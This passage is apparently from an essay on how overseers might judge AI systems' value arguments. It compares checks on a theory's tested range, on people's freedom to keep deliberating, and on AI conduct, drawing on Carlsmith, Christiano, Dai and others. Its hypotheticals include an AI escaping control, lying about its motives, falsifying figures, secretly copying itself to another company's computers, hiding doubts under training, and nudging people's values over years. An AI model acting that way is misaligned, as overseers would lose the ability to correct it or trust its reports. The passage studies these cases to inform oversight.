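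The same safeguard can fail. If most possible atmospheres would slowly drive people mad and only the normal one keeps them sane, the AI would disregard the sane version as an exception. Christiano, Cotra and Xu therefore propose that the AI favour conditions like the ones people are adapted to. That seems sensible for air, but it is harder to say which conditions people need to think well about morality.

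### Is the AI behaving badly?

Carlsmith thinks safety requires much less philosophy than many researchers suppose. Some of the worst things an AI could do are killing people, escaping its developers' control, and lying about its motives, and nobody needs a subtle moral theory to see that these are unacceptable. For example, an overseer can forbid an AI to falsify the welfare figures for world B without being able to rank Parfit's worlds.

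People's ideas of good conduct don't have to be perfect. If an AI tried to be as honest as possible by some definition, it might seek out strange cases where the definition gives absurd results. An AI that merely avoids dishonesty while doing its job will meet fewer such cases. Carlsmith concludes that a concept only has to withstand as much pressure as a particular AI will put on it.

People can also recover from many philosophical mistakes. They constantly disagree about whether a remark was dishonest or whether a fetus is a person, so some of them must be wrong, yet society still functions. Such mistakes can do great harm, but Carlsmith is most concerned about those that permanently put humanity on the wrong path.

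Buhl and colleagues use a similar idea to define low-stakes work. Suppose that one bad decision costs at most ρ, and that the AI makes k decisions before its developers can retrain it. The damage before they correct it is then at most

ρ × k,

and the work is low-stakes if this is small compared with everything at risk. With ρ at £1,000 and k at 500, a company could lose £500,000, which a large company can survive. An irreversible decision about humanity's future is different, because a single mistake could cost almost everything and retraining would not undo it.

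Carlsmith would therefore first build AI systems that follow instructions and don't go rogue, then use them to work on harder problems, such as how to govern the settlement of space. Manipulation is the one problem that can't be left until later.

The main weakness of judging only an AI's conduct is that the AI can be wrong even when there is no misconduct for an overseer to find. Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI systems doing research could combine results that are each correct into an overconfident assessment of safety. They also expect AI systems' errors to be more alike than human researchers' errors.

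### Can people afford to hold back?

These approaches all depend on people having time to leave hard questions open. Dai doubts that they will have it, for three main reasons.

One is that a group that declines to use theory B, or waits for its later selves to decide, may lose to a competitor that uses it right away. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption offers some hope. It holds that if an AI with bad goals finds a way to gain influence, a careful AI can usually copy the method and save the influence for people to use later. If careful AI systems start with 99% of the world's resources, they can divide into 99 groups, each as large as the reckless 1%, and should end up with about 99% of the influence.

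Christiano treats this as a default and lists eleven ways it could fail. For example, the reckless 1% might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything, and people who want to survive cannot copy that strategy. Dai adds that a careful AI will defer to its users even when they are mistaken, while its rivals exploit those mistakes.

Dai also expects some mistakes to be permanent. People might use AI to lock in their present religion or ideology, perhaps to prove their loyalty to it. Christiano shares this worry and is inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment. He guessed that bad deliberation would reduce the future's potential value by about 20%, with half of that loss coming from mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid. But Dai thought the loss could easily exceed 50%, partly because societies may reason well only under competitive pressure. If so,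 giving people unlimited time and safety to think could make their thinking worse.

Dai still worries that AI will surpass people in most fields while lagging in philosophy, and that by then it will be too late to stop. In Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Dai and the interviewer Fin Moorhouse discussed whether such a lag is inevitable. Dai sees one narrow way out, if the AI systems themselves realise they are bad at philosophy and understand how dangerous that is.

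One critic replied that people would notice if an AI was bad at philosophy and would be reluctant to give it power, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. This seems too optimistic. Mathematicians can run a proof through a checker, but a poor philosophical argument can look excellent, and the experiments on explanations suggest that good writing raises people's confidence more reliably than their accuracy.

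Training could make the lag harder to detect. Dai argues that a philosophically competent AI should be unsure whether serving people is always right, because nobody has established what values are. Training that rewards certainty on this point might suppress the AI's philosophical reasoning or teach it to hide its doubts. A commenter suggested having one system do philosophy while others only follow instructions. That might protect the first system's reasoning, but overseers would still have to decide whether to believe its conclusions.

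Dai admits that the specific arguments for expecting AI to be bad at philosophy are not very strong, and bases the case mainly on how little anyone knows. Dai favours pausing AI development because chances to improve the future disappear as the transition to advanced AI proceeds, and a pause would give people time to work on AI's philosophical competence. Another critic supports some research of this kind, but with a much narrower aim than solving every philosophical problem. The critic fears that an unsolvable problem could otherwise become a permanent argument for policies with very large downsides.

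The researcher mentioned earlier, who thinks ethical questions have no correct answers until people deliberate, gives a different reply: debate and the choice of how to deliberate are separate problems. On this view, questions whose right answers take a lot of work to find will cause trouble for debate in technical subjects before they do in philosophy, so researchers can look for solutions that work in any subject.

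This is a good defence of debate for technical research, the only use Buhl and colleagues propose. The defence is much weaker if developers use debate to judge value arguments. Irving describes debate as a shortcut through a huge computation built partly from human answers, and asks separately whether the full computation would be safe and whether training finds a good shortcut. Biased human answers can make the full computation unsafe, however well the debaters argue.

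### What would each question miss?

| What overseers judge | What it asks of people | What it assumes about the AI | What it would miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether a theory is within its tested range | Recognising unfamiliar cases, and going without an answer | A debater will point out when an argument leaves the range | Mistakes about familiar cases |
| Whether people are safe and free to keep thinking | Patience, and sensible choices about whom to trust next | It answers plain factual questions honestly and can protect people | Slow changes in values that look harmless each day |
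| Whether the AI is behaving badly | Recognising plain misconduct and acting on it | Its misconduct is visible, and it follows instructions otherwise | Sincere mistakes, including permanent ones |

Suppose an AI recommends a treaty that binds all future generations to maximise total welfare. An overseer who asks whether the argument stays within the range of choices people have actually faced would object that nobody has ever had to choose between a thousand excellent lives and a billion barely good ones. An overseer who asks whether people can keep reconsidering the question would object that the treaty stops them from changing their minds. An overseer who checks only the AI's conduct might approve, since the AI gave honest advice and broke no rules.

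If the AI instead gave sound advice about a school budget while secretly copying itself to another company's computers, the advice would give overseers no reason to question how far any theory applies. Only an overseer watching the AI's conduct would be likely to catch the copying.

A harder case is an AI that spends ten years discussing everyday decisions with people, always giving total welfare a little more weight than they would. Every decision is familiar, everyone is safe, and the AI never lies. By the end, people might propose the treaty themselves. An overseer could still object to its permanence, but by then might want it too.
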